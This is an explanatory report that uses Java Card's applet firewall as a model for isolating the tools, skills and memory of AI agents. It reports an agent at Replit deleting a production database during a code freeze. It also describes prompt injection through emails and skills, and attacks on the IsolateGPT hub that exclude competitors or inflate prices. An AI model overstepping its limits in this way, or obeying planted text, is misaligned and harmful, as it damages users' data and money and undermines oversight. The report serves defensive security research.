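# Java Card's applet firewall as a model for isolating AI components on a shared platform

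## Smart cards and AI agents as platforms shared by distrusting components

Java Card is a software platform that lets several small applications, or applets, run on one smart card chip. The applets may come from companies with no reason to trust one another, such as a bank and an airline. The platform therefore includes an applet firewall, a run-time check that stops one company's applet from using another's data unless the owner has allowed it. AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act, and it usually draws on tools, instructions and stored notes from many suppliers. These components share an environment with access to the same user's mail, files and money. How much of the card's solution an agent platform can adopt depends on which parts work only because a card is tiny, can be checked thoroughly and is physically closed.

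No published work seems to apply Java Card's design to AI agents, so the comparison is this report's own. The closest published analogy is with operating systems, in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). Smart card chips do appear in proposals for agents, but in another role. *Agentic AI Identity Management Needs a Hardware Root of Trust* (Perez and Lamberger, 2026) suggests keeping an agent's identity and credentials in such a chip, but does not specify how to isolate the agent's own components from one another.

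### The card and its applets

A smart card is a plastic card with a small chip that contains a processor and some memory. The chip has no battery, so it runs only while a reader, such as a payment terminal or a ticket gate, supplies power. A smart card is one form of secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that keeps keys and programs apart from the device around it. A SIM is another, and many phones have a secure element on the circuit board. Thales, which makes SIM and bank cards, says in its article *No code checker can't be broken* that Java Card runs on billions of them.

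Programmers write applets in a reduced version of Java. A compiler turns the program into bytecode, which is a set of instructions for a virtual machine. The virtual machine is a processor simulated by software on the chip, so the same applet can run on chips from different makers. It also helps with security because it can check each instruction before carrying it out. A CAP file delivers the bytecode of one or more applets to the card. Each applet on the card has an application identifier (AID), a number of 5 to 16 bytes that begins with a code for the company that provides the applet.

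The card runtime runs the applets and consists of the virtual machine, a library of standard functions and some support services. Oracle's *Java Card Platform Runtime Environment Specification, Classic Edition Version 3.1* (2021) sets out what every card runtime must do. The virtual machine on a card lasts as long as the chip, whereas a desktop Java virtual machine ends when its process ends, and the program's objects are lost. A loss of power only suspends the card's virtual machine, which recovers its objects from persistent memory at the next reset. A programming mistake that exposes one company's data can therefore stay on a card for years.

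To install an applet, the card runtime calls its install method, which creates the applet's objects and registers it under its AID. If installation fails, the runtime undoes any changes made to persistent memory. Once installed, the applet stays inactive until a reader sends a SELECT command containing its AID. Every command goes through the runtime, which finds the matching applet by comparing the bytes of the AID. The runtime calls the current applet's deselect method and then the new applet's select method, which may refuse the selection. If the new applet accepts, the runtime passes it the SELECT command and each later command on the same channel. The applet's response goes back to the reader with a two-byte status code, which is hexadecimal 9000 for success. If the applet fails with an unexpected error, the runtime catches it and returns a generic failure code.

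### The agent and its parts

A language model on its own can only take in text and produce text. The agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, turns that output into action. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime sends the model the request, the conversation so far, relevant notes about the user (such as a home town) and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a call to a weather service. The runtime extracts the call, runs it, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, and the model then calls the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps. The text that the model reads at each step is its context window.

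A tool is a program with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that sends an email or searches the web. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats as the standard link between agents and the outside world. Memory consists of notes that are kept after a conversation ends, which many agents store as text files. An agent may also give part of a task to a sub-agent, which is another model instance with its own instructions.

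Skills have no close counterpart on a card. A skill is a package of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the usual format, which has been an open standard since December 2025. The file begins with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. In the paper's example, a skill for PDF files tells the model to run an extraction script, permits it to read any PDF in the current folder and has it download files from the network when necessary. Pirch and colleagues point out that people often mistake a skill for a fixed procedure. The model decides during the task which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context window.

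A card reader selects an applet by its AID, a number that either matches or does not. But a model chooses a skill based on a description written by the skill's supplier. The supplier can therefore try to word the description so that the model uses the skill more often, or in the wrong situation.

The same mixing of text and control makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. Agent runtimes try to keep the two apart. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running agents on phones and similar devices, describes the common arrangement, in which a system prompt carries the trusted rules and a user prompt carries requests, history and outside data that may be hostile. The model reads both, and nothing in its construction forces it to obey only the system prompt. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, explains that an attacker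 exploits this by planting instructions in an email, a web page or a document that the agent will read for its user. The agent carries them out with the user's privileges, and the user never sees the attack. An attacker can steal data when an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An applet on a card can receive hostile data too, but the virtual machine executes only bytecode, so the data becomes dangerous through a fault in the software, whereas an agent has to read outside text and act on it to be useful.

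### Who could lose what

The companies that share a smart card distrust one another. A bank that puts a payment applet on the chip has to protect its keys and the money they control. An airline on the same chip has to protect points and customer records, and may not want a competitor to learn who its customers are. The card's issuer is responsible for the whole card. The cardholder can lose money and privacy, but is also a possible attacker, because they have the chip and may want to increase their balance. How much the companies can know about the other applets on the chip depends on the type of card. *Java Card System*, a protection profile (a list of security requirements for certifying a type of product), distinguishes closed cards, which accept no applets after issue, from open cards, which do. On an open card, the bank's applet may share the chip with an applet written after the card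 was made.

Most agent platforms resemble the open card, but with far looser control over which components are admitted. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an agent that users run on their own machines and extend with skills from public marketplaces, along with three similar systems. They report that more than a million skills are available and that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Users have the most to lose: their correspondence, passwords, money and files. Tool suppliers risk having their services misused through access that a user granted in good faith. The agent's operator has to rely on its memory, where a planted sentence can influence decisions long after the conversation that introduced it.

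Harm can also occur without an attacker. *AgentBound*, a paper on confining agents' tools, describes an incident at Replit, a programming platform, in which a coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on code changes. The agent had access to the database and was confused by empty inputs.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model itself, which decides what an agent does next, should be treated as completely untrusted because an attacker may be able to make it produce any output. On a smart card, by contrast, designers can distrust every applet and still rely on the processor to carry out instructions as written.

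### Accidents and attackers

Oracle's specification presents the applet firewall mainly as protection against developer mistakes and design oversights that might leak sensitive data to another applet. If a programmer leaves a reference to an internal object (in effect, the object's address) where any applet can find it, another company's applet can pick up the reference. When that applet tries to use it, the firewall compares the object's owner with the applet and blocks the access. The specification adds that the firewall also protects objects against "incorrect code" that has reached the card. The passage does not mention attackers, but the same checks apply to deliberately malicious code.

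Certification has relied on the firewall more heavily than that description suggests. The *Java Card Protection Profile Collection* (2006), from Sun Microsystems, which was responsible for Java Card until Oracle bought the company in 2010, calls the firewall and bytecode verification, a check of an applet's code for illegal operations, the two cornerstones of the platform's security. It is an old question in computer security whether a barrier against mistakes also holds against malice. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, found that the barriers in the commercial systems of the day did not. Their designers had assumed a benign environment, so "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors."

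Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use; the entry where they meet lists what the monitor allows, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three conditions:

1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter it, its decisions are worth nothing.
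2. It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to meet the other two conditions itself.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The third condition is stricter than it sounds, because Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates it with being capable of proof. The first volume uses GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, to show how the conditions work together. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended the check while most of the operating system ran on that user's behalf, which broke the second condition. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it broke the third condition, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to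 analyse completely.

By the same reasoning, written rules, a common safeguard in agents, are inadequate. Pirch and colleagues found that agents usually keep security guidance in the text files that shape their behaviour, and that later text in the context window can override it because only the model applies it. If a sentence such as "never pay without asking" is the only protection for the user's money, the model is the monitor. Anyone who can add text to the model's context can tamper with it, and nobody knows how to prove a large language model correct. A check in the agent runtime might meet the conditions, provided that no tool or skill can act without passing through it.

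The monitor always depends on other parts of the system. NIST's glossary defines *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce its security policy. In practical terms, it is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. For a card, this means the chip, the card runtime and whatever decides which code may be loaded. For an agent, it means at least the agent runtime, the operating system beneath it and the machine they run on, plus the model wherever a protection depends on the model's good behaviour. Anderson's concept also depends on correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Smart card makers cannot assume physical security, because an attacker can take a card home.

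### The running example

Researchers have long used an electronic purse, an applet that stores money on the card, to study how applets interact. Bieber, Cazin and colleagues (2002) use one in *Checking Secure Interactions of Smart Card Applets* to illustrate a method for card issuers to check a new applet against those already loaded. *Checking absence of illicit applet interaction*, a set of lecture slides, describes a similar case from the card maker Gemplus, with purse, loyalty and card-issuer applets that communicate. The card in the running example has a purse and two loyalty applets, each from a different company and each in its own CAP file. The card's counterpart is an AI assistant that arranges travel for one user.

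| Platform | Component | Supplier | What it holds or can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Electronic purse | A bank | The balance, a record of purchases and the keys that authorise payments |
| Card | Airline loyalty applet | An airline | The holder's miles and membership details |
| Card | Car-rental loyalty applet | A car-rental company | The holder's rental points and membership details |
| Assistant | Mail tool | A mail provider | Reads and sends the user's email |
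| Assistant | Payment tool | A payment company | Spends the user's money |
| Assistant | Travel skill | A third party unknown to the user | Instructions and a script for finding and booking trips |
| Assistant | Shared memory | The assistant's operator | Notes on the user's plans, preferences and past bookings, open to every other component |

These components have legitimate reasons to interact. A purchase with the purse should earn miles, so the airline's applet needs to be notified of it, but the applet does not need the purse's keys or a record of the holder's other spending. Similarly, the travel skill needs the dates from an emailed invitation and a way to pay for the flight, but not the rest of the mailbox or unrestricted access to the user's money.

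## Dividing the platform into isolated parts

A Java Card chip stores the objects of all its applets in one memory, so the card runtime separates them by recording each object's firewall context and owner. A firewall context is a protected object space, and an owner is either one applet or the runtime itself.

### Firewall contexts and owners

Oracle's specification requires one firewall context for each CAP file that contains applets. Older texts describe one context per package (a unit of Java code) because a CAP file used to hold only one package. Each applet in the running example has its own CAP file and therefore its own context. When the purse creates an object to record a purchase, the runtime assigns the object to the active context and makes the purse its owner.

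The firewall compares contexts, not owners. Suppose the airline and the car-rental company had hired the same developer, who delivered both loyalty applets in one CAP file. Each applet would still have its own AID and its own objects, but the two would share a context, so the firewall would not separate them. The airline's code could read the rental points directly, and the runtime would raise no error because the specification permits the access. This rule is convenient for a company that splits one product into several applets, but competitors whose applets share a CAP file lose their protection from each other without any warning.

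A CAP file that contains only library code gets no firewall context. When an applet uses the library, objects the library creates belong to that applet's firewall context. The purse and the airline's applet can therefore share code without sharing data. Static fields, which are variables attached to a class rather than an object, are an exception. Classes belong to no firewall context, so any applet can read a public static field. If the field refers to an object, the firewall still protects that object.

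The card runtime has its own firewall context with special privileges. It can call any method and read any field on the card, and it needs this access to start applets and pass them commands. Applets can reach the runtime only through the services it offers. Under the specification, the runtime may call only four named methods of an applet, which handle selection, deselection, commands and requests for a shareable interface, plus methods on objects that an applet has passed to the standard library. But nothing on the card enforces that limit, so a fault in the runtime can expose every applet.

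### What the card clears between applets

Applets also take turns using the same working memory, so one applet could read data left by another. An applet can keep temporary data, such as the key for one session with a reader, in a transient object. The runtime never stores the object's contents in persistent memory, and the programmer chooses when it erases them. Data in a CLEAR_ON_RESET object lasts until the card resets. The runtime erases data in a CLEAR_ON_DESELECT object when the reader deselects the applet, unless another applet from the same firewall context is still active. It does so even if the reader's next SELECT command fails or selects the same applet again. Until the runtime erases CLEAR_ON_DESELECT data, only code in the selected applet's firewall context can use it.

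The other shared place is the command buffer, an array that carries commands in from the reader and responses back out. Every firewall context can read it, so the runtime must make the old contents unavailable before it selects another applet. The runtime also blocks attempts to store a reference to the buffer for later use. These measures do not protect the buffer while one applet is calling another. If the purse calls the airline's applet while a PIN is still in the buffer, the airline's code can read the PIN. The specification makes the purse's programmer responsible for preventing that.

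### Boundaries in an agent

An agent has no single object space to divide. Its text, files, permissions and running programs all need some form of separation. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey the research and organise it around five boundaries:

- **User and agent:** a user's text should remain a request and not override the operator's rules.
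- **Agent and tool:** a tool should add an ability without taking over the agent's decisions.
- **Agent and execution:** the system should be able to check or block a decision before it becomes an action.
- **Agent and agent:** a message from one agent should not control another.
- **System and environment:** web pages, emails and stored notes should remain observations, not commands.

The survey gives each interface *i* a contract, Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), which sets the trust, authority, capabilities and state that a transfer across it may have. Crossing a boundary violates isolation only if the transfer exceeds the contract. When a failure crosses several boundaries, Jing and colleagues classify it by the first contract broken. For example, if a planted email makes the travel assistant buy a ticket, the failure begins at the boundary with the environment, where the model treats the email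 as an instruction, and then spreads to the payment.

A card can compare two firewall contexts to decide whether to allow an ordinary access. The survey's contracts are much harder to check, because whether a sentence has gained authority depends on what the model does with it. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks stable definitions of authority, trust and privilege for a complete agent workflow.

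The designer of an agent platform also has to choose what counts as one isolated part. The table shows four possible choices for the travel assistant. The last one assumes that a couple shares the assistant.

| One part per | What it protects | What it costs | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or skill | The payment tool from text that has taken over the mail tool | More model calls and more requests for permission | Bookings become slow, and the user approves requests without reading them |
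| Supplier | One company's data from another company | No protection between tools from the same supplier | A planted email also takes over the mail provider's calendar tool, and no check fails |
| Task | Later trips from text planted during an earlier one | Useful details disappear when the task ends | The assistant keeps asking for the same passport number, or, if the task is too broad, an old email influences a new payment |
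| User | Each partner's plans and preferences from the other | The assistant cannot apply what it learned from one partner to the other | One partner gets a hotel that suits the other |

Dividing the platform by supplier is closest to the card's rule, since a CAP file usually comes from one company. Researchers have mostly tested designs that divide it by tool, task or user.

### Isolating each tool: IsolateGPT

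*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes an early design that divides an agent by tool. The components are apps, each with a plain-language description and usually a connection to an online service. IsolateGPT runs each app in a "spoke", a separate operating-system process with its own model instance and memory, whereas popular agents put the text from all their tools into one context window. The operating system limits what the process can do, and the app can contact only its own internet domain.

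A central hub connects the spokes. It stores a memory of all the user's interactions and runs a planner, a language model that chooses apps for each request. The hub and the spokes exchange messages through operators, which are ordinary programs. Wu and colleagues built the operators without language models so that text in a message could not take control of them.

Suppose the user asks to email a report that is stored on a cloud drive:

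1. The hub's planner picks the email app as the main app and the drive app as its helper.
2. With the user's permission, the hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file, and its operator asks the hub for an app that can fetch one.
4. The hub replies with the required message formats and a temporary identifier, without revealing which app will answer.
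5. The email spoke sends its request through the hub, and the drive spoke returns the file the same way. The operators drop any message in the wrong format.

The user has to approve the call for help, the request itself, and the reply. An approval can cover one action, a session, or all future exchanges between two apps, but the user cannot permanently approve irreversible actions such as sending an email. If the call for help does not fit the hub's plan, the permission dialog includes a warning.

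Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had the same features but no isolation, using GPT-4 for both. They ran 1,598 attacks that tried to take over an app or steal data from an app or the system's memory. Of these, 20.2% succeeded on the version without isolation, while 7.6% reached a permission dialog on IsolateGPT, and every one of those dialogs carried a warning. The researchers assumed that users refuse when they see a warning, so the protection is weaker for anyone who approves the request anyway.

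Two of the four IsolateGPT case studies involved no attacker. In one, a user gave a medical app details of recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The version without isolation passed the medical details to the travel app because both apps asked for "personal" information. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing them. In the other, an app for writing fiction told the model to be imaginative, and an app for diagnosing symptoms told it to be factual. Without isolation, the model mixed fiction with diagnosis when it answered a question about fatigue and pain.

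Isolation did not make the system less capable on the benchmarks. On tasks that required several apps to work together, the versions with and without isolation both gave the correct final answer 95% of the time. Isolation did make the system slower, but it added less than 30% to the time for about three-quarters of the queries. The average time for tasks with collaborating apps rose from 25 to 49 seconds, mainly because each spoke has to make its own plan. Model fees on a sample of queries rose by a factor of 1.85. The timings don't include the user's effort in granting permissions, because the researchers approved them all automatically. Newer models are faster and cheaper, but the system would still need the extra planning and interrupt users for permission.

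IsolateGPT is not designed to stop an attack within a single app. If a malicious email takes over the email spoke, the attacker can do whatever that spoke is allowed to do. Java Card has the same limit, because the firewall does not protect an applet from faults in its own code.

### A fresh context window for each task

Dividing the platform by task limits how long planted text can influence an agent. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that duration in an ordinary agent that keeps every tool result in its context window. On tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the planted text arrived with the first result, 15% with the second, 6% with the third and never with the fourth. Text that arrives early is part of the model's input for every later decision, so it has more chances to influence the agent.

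In this design, the main agent starts a sub-agent, called a worker, for each tool call. The worker reads the tool's output in a fresh context window. It can return only values that match a specified data format, and ordinary code checks the match. The rest of the worker's text never reaches the main agent. The card's CLEAR_ON_DESELECT memory has much the same purpose, since it also keeps one activity's temporary data away from the next.

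Isolation alone reduced the success rate of attacks to 2.19%. With additional checks on tool calls and a filter for suspicious text, the rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, and 4.25% on another set. The agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than an undefended one, 64.4% against 63.5%. The format check can confirm that a value is a date, but not that it is the right date. If the format allows free text, the text can still contain an instruction.

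Permissions can outlast a task too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that issues temporary permissions and withdraws them as soon as a subtask ends. Rashidi also surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark, so the attack rates for IsolateGPT and AgentSys do not show which design is safer.

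Separate context windows contain an attack but do not make the model harder to fool. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes tests with two simulated robots, Alice and Bob. When one model call controlled both, text planted in Alice's observations affected Bob in 60% to 100% of runs, though each condition had only five runs. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, even with a shared planner and memory, but each robot remained vulnerable to text planted in its own observations.

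Dividing work among agents can also remove a protection. A model that sees a whole harmful request may refuse it, while a sub-agent that sees only "click this button" has no reason to refuse. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 arrangements of agents in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. In browser tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of harmful requests. When an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, divided the same requests among four specialists, the system completed 31%. It also succeeded on 98% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so a team that measured only usefulness would have preferred the less safe design.

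Hagag and colleagues also tried an orchestrator that gave a single sub-agent one action at a time and reviewed each result before continuing. This cut the share of harmful requests completed to 3% in browser tasks, but raised it from 9% to 25% in coding tasks. No arrangement was safest in every setting. The attacker in these tests was the user, not a hostile component, so the results are not evidence against isolating suppliers from one another. They do mean that some part of a divided system still has to judge the task as a whole. Java Card's designers did not face this problem, because an applet does not need to judge whether the cardholder's request is harmful.

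### Separate memories for users

If several people share an agent, its memory can carry one person's assumptions into another's work. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

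In their tests, contamination of this sort changed 57% to 71% of later answers. Those figures are not estimates of how often it happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately paired misleading conventions with related questions that the agent could otherwise answer correctly. Having a model remove user-specific details before the agent saved anything reduced contamination from 57% to 6% when the agent stored conversations from a messaging workspace. On one of the hospital datasets, where the stored records included program code, contamination fell only from 71% to 33%.

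A stricter approach is to give each user a separate memory. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie stored memories to a user's account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps all users' entries in one physical database but filters each search by user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a more complete division, with separate context windows, memories and tool responses for each user.

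A shared database can be safe if ordinary code checks the owner on every access. The card also keeps all its applets' objects in one memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which searches of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Splitting the store solved the problem, as did filtering by owner or checking the owner of each result.

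Complete separation prevents an agent from using what it learned with one person to help another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise called ShareMem, which shares reusable experience between users but keeps their preferences separate. The hospital example suggests that the two can be hard to tell apart, because "last year means the past 12 months" looks like general knowledge about the database but was one user's preference.

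### The orchestrator's privileged position

The travel assistant could be divided by component or by task. If it is divided by component, the mail tool, the payment tool and the travel skill each get their own model instance and portion of the shared memory. If it is divided by task, the assistant starts new workers for each trip and discards their context windows after the booking. Either way, the dates have to get from the mail tool to the travel skill, and the price from the travel skill to the payment tool. In many designs, an orchestrating model does this by reading each part's output and deciding what happens next.

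Like the card runtime's privileged firewall context, the orchestrator can reach every part. But the card runtime is a fixed program that evaluators can inspect, and it passes on an applet's response without treating it as an instruction. The orchestrator has to interpret what the parts return, and nobody has verified that it will ignore an instruction hidden in it.

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, used this weakness to attack IsolateGPT. The hub's planner reads the apps' descriptions, and another model in the hub reads their unfiltered output. Wu and colleagues had assumed that someone would vet the descriptions before users installed the apps. Li and colleagues dropped that assumption and tested three attacks with a pair of taxi apps, one of them malicious:

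- The malicious app's description told the planner to leave out its competitor. The user saw only one fare and did not know that the other app had been excluded.
- The malicious app's output claimed that all fare apps were compromised. The hub stopped before it had consulted the honest app.
- The malicious app's output made the hub report an inflated fare for the competitor.

Wu and colleagues had tested the same kind of price manipulation and reported that IsolateGPT blocked it. In their test, the malicious instruction stayed inside its own spoke. In the later attack, the isolation between the apps held, but the spoke repeated the instruction in its reply, and the hub that connects the apps followed it.

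Results from other systems also suggest that a failure in the orchestrator is especially damaging. In the tests reported in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks that spread by manipulating the orchestrator succeeded slightly less often than attacks through messages between agents (28% compared with 31%), but they did the most harm per success because they turned the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system.

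Li and colleagues' system makes the plan before the model reads anything from an app. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program with placeholders, such as "load document" and "summarise text". A second stage matches each placeholder with installed apps, checking each app separately so that one app's description cannot exclude another app. The system then runs the program in a fixed order, with any planned branches and loops, and an app's output cannot add steps.

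For the travel assistant, the plan might be to read the invitation, find a flight for its dates and buy the ticket. A hidden instruction in the invitation could still supply a false date but could not add a payment to a stranger. However, Wen and colleagues object that fixed plans prevent an agent from adapting to what it discovers. If the hosts wrote in the invitation that they had already booked the flight, the assistant would buy a second ticket unless its plan allowed for this.

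## Checking each access at run time

Firewall contexts protect an applet only if something compares them whenever code uses an object. The Java Card virtual machine makes this comparison before it runs any instruction that accesses an object. An agent runtime can check a tool call in much the same way, but it has no equivalent check for text the model has already read.

### The check before each instruction

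Oracle's *Java Card Platform Runtime Environment Specification, Classic Edition* (2021) lists the bytecodes that count as an access to an object:

- `getfield` and `putfield` read and write its fields.
- `invokevirtual` and `invokeinterface` call its methods.
- The `aload` and `astore` families read and write the elements of an array, and `arraylength` reads its length.
- `athrow` throws the object as an exception, which is Java's way of signalling an error.
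- `checkcast` and `instanceof` test its type.

Type tests are on the list because Java Card treats even learning the type of another applet's object as a violation, as Dietl, Müller and Poetzsch-Heffter explain in *A Type System for Checking Applet Isolation in Java Card*. Copying a reference is not on the list, so an applet can hold a reference to another company's object for years without breaking a rule.

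At any moment exactly one firewall context is active, normally that of the code now running. Before each listed instruction, the virtual machine compares the active context with the object's context and applies a few exceptions. It does so in a fixed order. For an array, the order is:

1. Allow the access if the card runtime's own context is active.
2. Refuse to store a reference to a temporary object, such as the command buffer.
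3. Refuse to read or write through an array view (a restricted window onto another array) that lacks the necessary permission.
4. Refuse access to CLEAR_ON_DESELECT data from outside the selected applet's context.
5. Allow the access if the array's owner is in the active context.
6. Allow the access if the array is global, as the command buffer is.
7. Refuse everything else.

Because the virtual machine tests for temporary objects before it tests for ownership, an applet cannot store a reference to the command buffer, even in an array it owns. When the virtual machine denies an access, it skips the instruction and throws a SecurityException.

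A method call also changes the active context if the called object belongs to another firewall context and the rules allow the call. The virtual machine saves the caller's context and owner on an internal stack, makes the object's context active, and restores the caller's context when the method returns or exits with an exception. Calls can nest until the stack runs out of space, and the runtime's own context is always at the bottom. The called method has only the rights of its own context, so rights do not accumulate along a chain of calls.

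Oracle's *Java Card System Multi-Assurance PP Configuration* (2025) restates the checks as numbered rules so that evaluators can demand a formal model of them. In these rules, an entry point is an object through which applets call the runtime's services.

| Rule | Object | What an applet may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.JAVA.1 | Entry point or global array | Call its methods, throw it, test its type | None |
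| R.JAVA.2 | Ordinary persistent object | Use its fields or elements, call its methods, throw it | Its firewall context is active |
| R.JAVA.3 | Shareable object in another firewall context | Test or convert its type | The target type is a shareable interface |
| R.JAVA.4 | Shareable object in another firewall context | Call a method | The method belongs to a shareable interface, and the server applet is free to take the call |
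| R.JAVA.5 | New object | Create it | It is an ordinary or a shareable object |
| R.JAVA.6 | Global array | Read and write its elements, read its length | None |
| R.JAVA.7 | Array view | Nothing: the rule forbids writing | The view lacks write permission |
| R.JAVA.8 | Array view | Nothing: the rule forbids reading | The view lacks read permission |

R.JAVA.4 includes the condition about a free server applet because a card reader can hold several sessions, called logical channels, with one card. Some applets can handle only one session at a time, and the condition stops a call from reaching such an applet while it is in use on another channel. R.JAVA.5 prevents an applet from presenting its own object as one of the runtime's entry points.

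### An allowed access and a refused one

Dietl and colleagues describe a faulty pair of applets in which one call succeeds and the next fails. The same mistake could occur when the purse reports a purchase to the airline's loyalty applet:

1. The purse holds a reference to the airline's shareable object and runs `invokeinterface` to call its method for adding miles. The object belongs to the airline's firewall context, while the purse's is active. The virtual machine still allows the call, because the method belongs to a shareable interface and the airline's applet is free.
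2. The virtual machine saves the purse's context on the stack and makes the airline's context active.
3. The airline's method runs `putfield` to increase the miles. The contexts match, so the virtual machine allows it. If the method tried to read the purse's record of purchases, the virtual machine would refuse, even though the purse made the call.
4. The method creates a status object to report success and returns a reference to it. The virtual machine restores the purse's context.
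5. The purse runs `invokevirtual` on the status object to ask whether the update worked. The object belongs to the airline, whose context was active when the method created it. It is neither shareable nor an entry point, so the virtual machine throws a SecurityException.

Both companies wanted the purse to read that status, but the firewall cannot distinguish a mistake from an attack, so it treats them the same way. The airline's programmer could fix the mistake by giving the status object a shareable interface or by returning a plain true-or-false value, which has no owner.

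### Static fields and methods

Classes belong to no firewall context, so the virtual machine has no context to compare when code uses a static field or method. Any applet can use the instructions `getstatic` and `putstatic`, except to store a reference to a temporary object. Oracle states in the 2025 module that static access has no firewall rules.

If the airline's applet keeps its miles-per-euro rate in a public static field, another company's applet that can link to the field can change the rate. Applets can also use static fields to pass each other references without requesting a shareable object from the runtime. Static methods run in the caller's firewall context, so if the purse calls one supplied by the airline, the airline's code runs with the purse's rights.

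Other mechanisms have to protect static members. Java's rules stop outside code from using a private field, and the installer checks that each link to an external static field or method is permitted. Oracle lets makers of card runtimes repeat some of the language checks while the code runs, but does not require it. Static members therefore depend mostly on checks made before the applet starts.

### Finding violations before the code runs

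A run-time check has two drawbacks for Dietl and colleagues. It slows the applet down, and it reveals a programmer's mistake only after the company has issued the card, when correcting it may be very expensive. Their alternative is a type system, a set of rules that a tool can check in the source code. It adds one of four tags to each reference:

- **intern:** the object is in the active firewall context.
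- **pep:** the object is a permanent entry point of the runtime.
- **tep:** the object is a temporary entry point or a global array.
- **any:** the object may be in any firewall context.

The tag determines what the code can do. For example, reading a field requires an `intern` reference, and a call through an `any` reference must use a shareable interface.

An object can be internal to one applet and external to another, so the tag has to change when a reference crosses the boundary. The type system handles this with an operator that combines the tag of the called object with the tag of the result:

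(γ, T) ∗ (i, S) = (a, S), if γ ≠ i

γ is the tag of the called object, T is its type, and S is the type of the result; i stands for intern and a for any. In all other cases the result keeps its tag. The airline's method declares its status object as intern, but the result becomes any for the purse because the purse calls the method through an any reference. The status class is not a shareable interface, so the tool rejects the purse's next call before the code is put on a card.

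Dietl and colleagues prove that the tags always match the objects' real firewall contexts. They also prove an isolation theorem: if an expression passes the checks and finishes normally without the firewall, it gives the same result with the firewall switched on. The only exceptions are certain casts, where the programmer asserts that a reference tagged any is really internal. An applet needs such a cast when it reads its own object back from a static field or gets one back from another applet, and the virtual machine still has to check it.

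Most references can take a default tag, so programmers need to add few by hand. But the system checks source code, while a card receives bytecode, which an attacker can write directly. The researchers suggest adapting the rules so that a verifier can apply them when the applet is loaded. The card could then drop all run-time checks except those for casts, but isolation would depend on the verifier being correct.

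Much less of an agent's behavior can be checked in advance, because the model chooses its next action while it works. Fixed plans like those of Li and colleagues allow the most checking in advance, since the plan is a short program that exists before any app supplies data.

### What counts as an access in an agent

An agent runtime can intercept a tool call, a file read or a network request because each has a definite form and can be stopped before it takes effect. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls because an agent acts on the outside world only through them, and because each call has a name and typed arguments.

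The runtime cannot check each time a model uses text in its context window. Once the runtime has placed an email beside the user's request, the model processes both together. No instruction marks the point at which the model uses the email, and no mechanism enforces the email's ownership. A written order to ignore instructions in emails is not an access check, because the model has already read the email when it decides whether to obey. If the model follows the email's instructions, it acts with the rights of the agent that read them, just as a static method on the card runs with the rights of its caller. The runtime can therefore check whether to put a document into the context window, and it can check the actions the model proposes afterwards, but it cannot check how the model uses the document in between.

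### Four agents tested as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues use operating systems as a guide to where these checks belong. They compare the model to an untrusted user and the agent runtime to the kernel, the privileged core that controls access to the machine. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel, and skills correspond to programs. The context window corresponds to working memory, and the agent's files to disk storage. The gateway that receives messages corresponds to the network interface, and timed tasks to the scheduler.

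An operating system enforces its boundaries from below, where a user's program cannot interfere. In many current agents, the model's output, the tools, the memory and file access are all handled at one level of privilege. To see what this means in practice, the researchers examined four agents:

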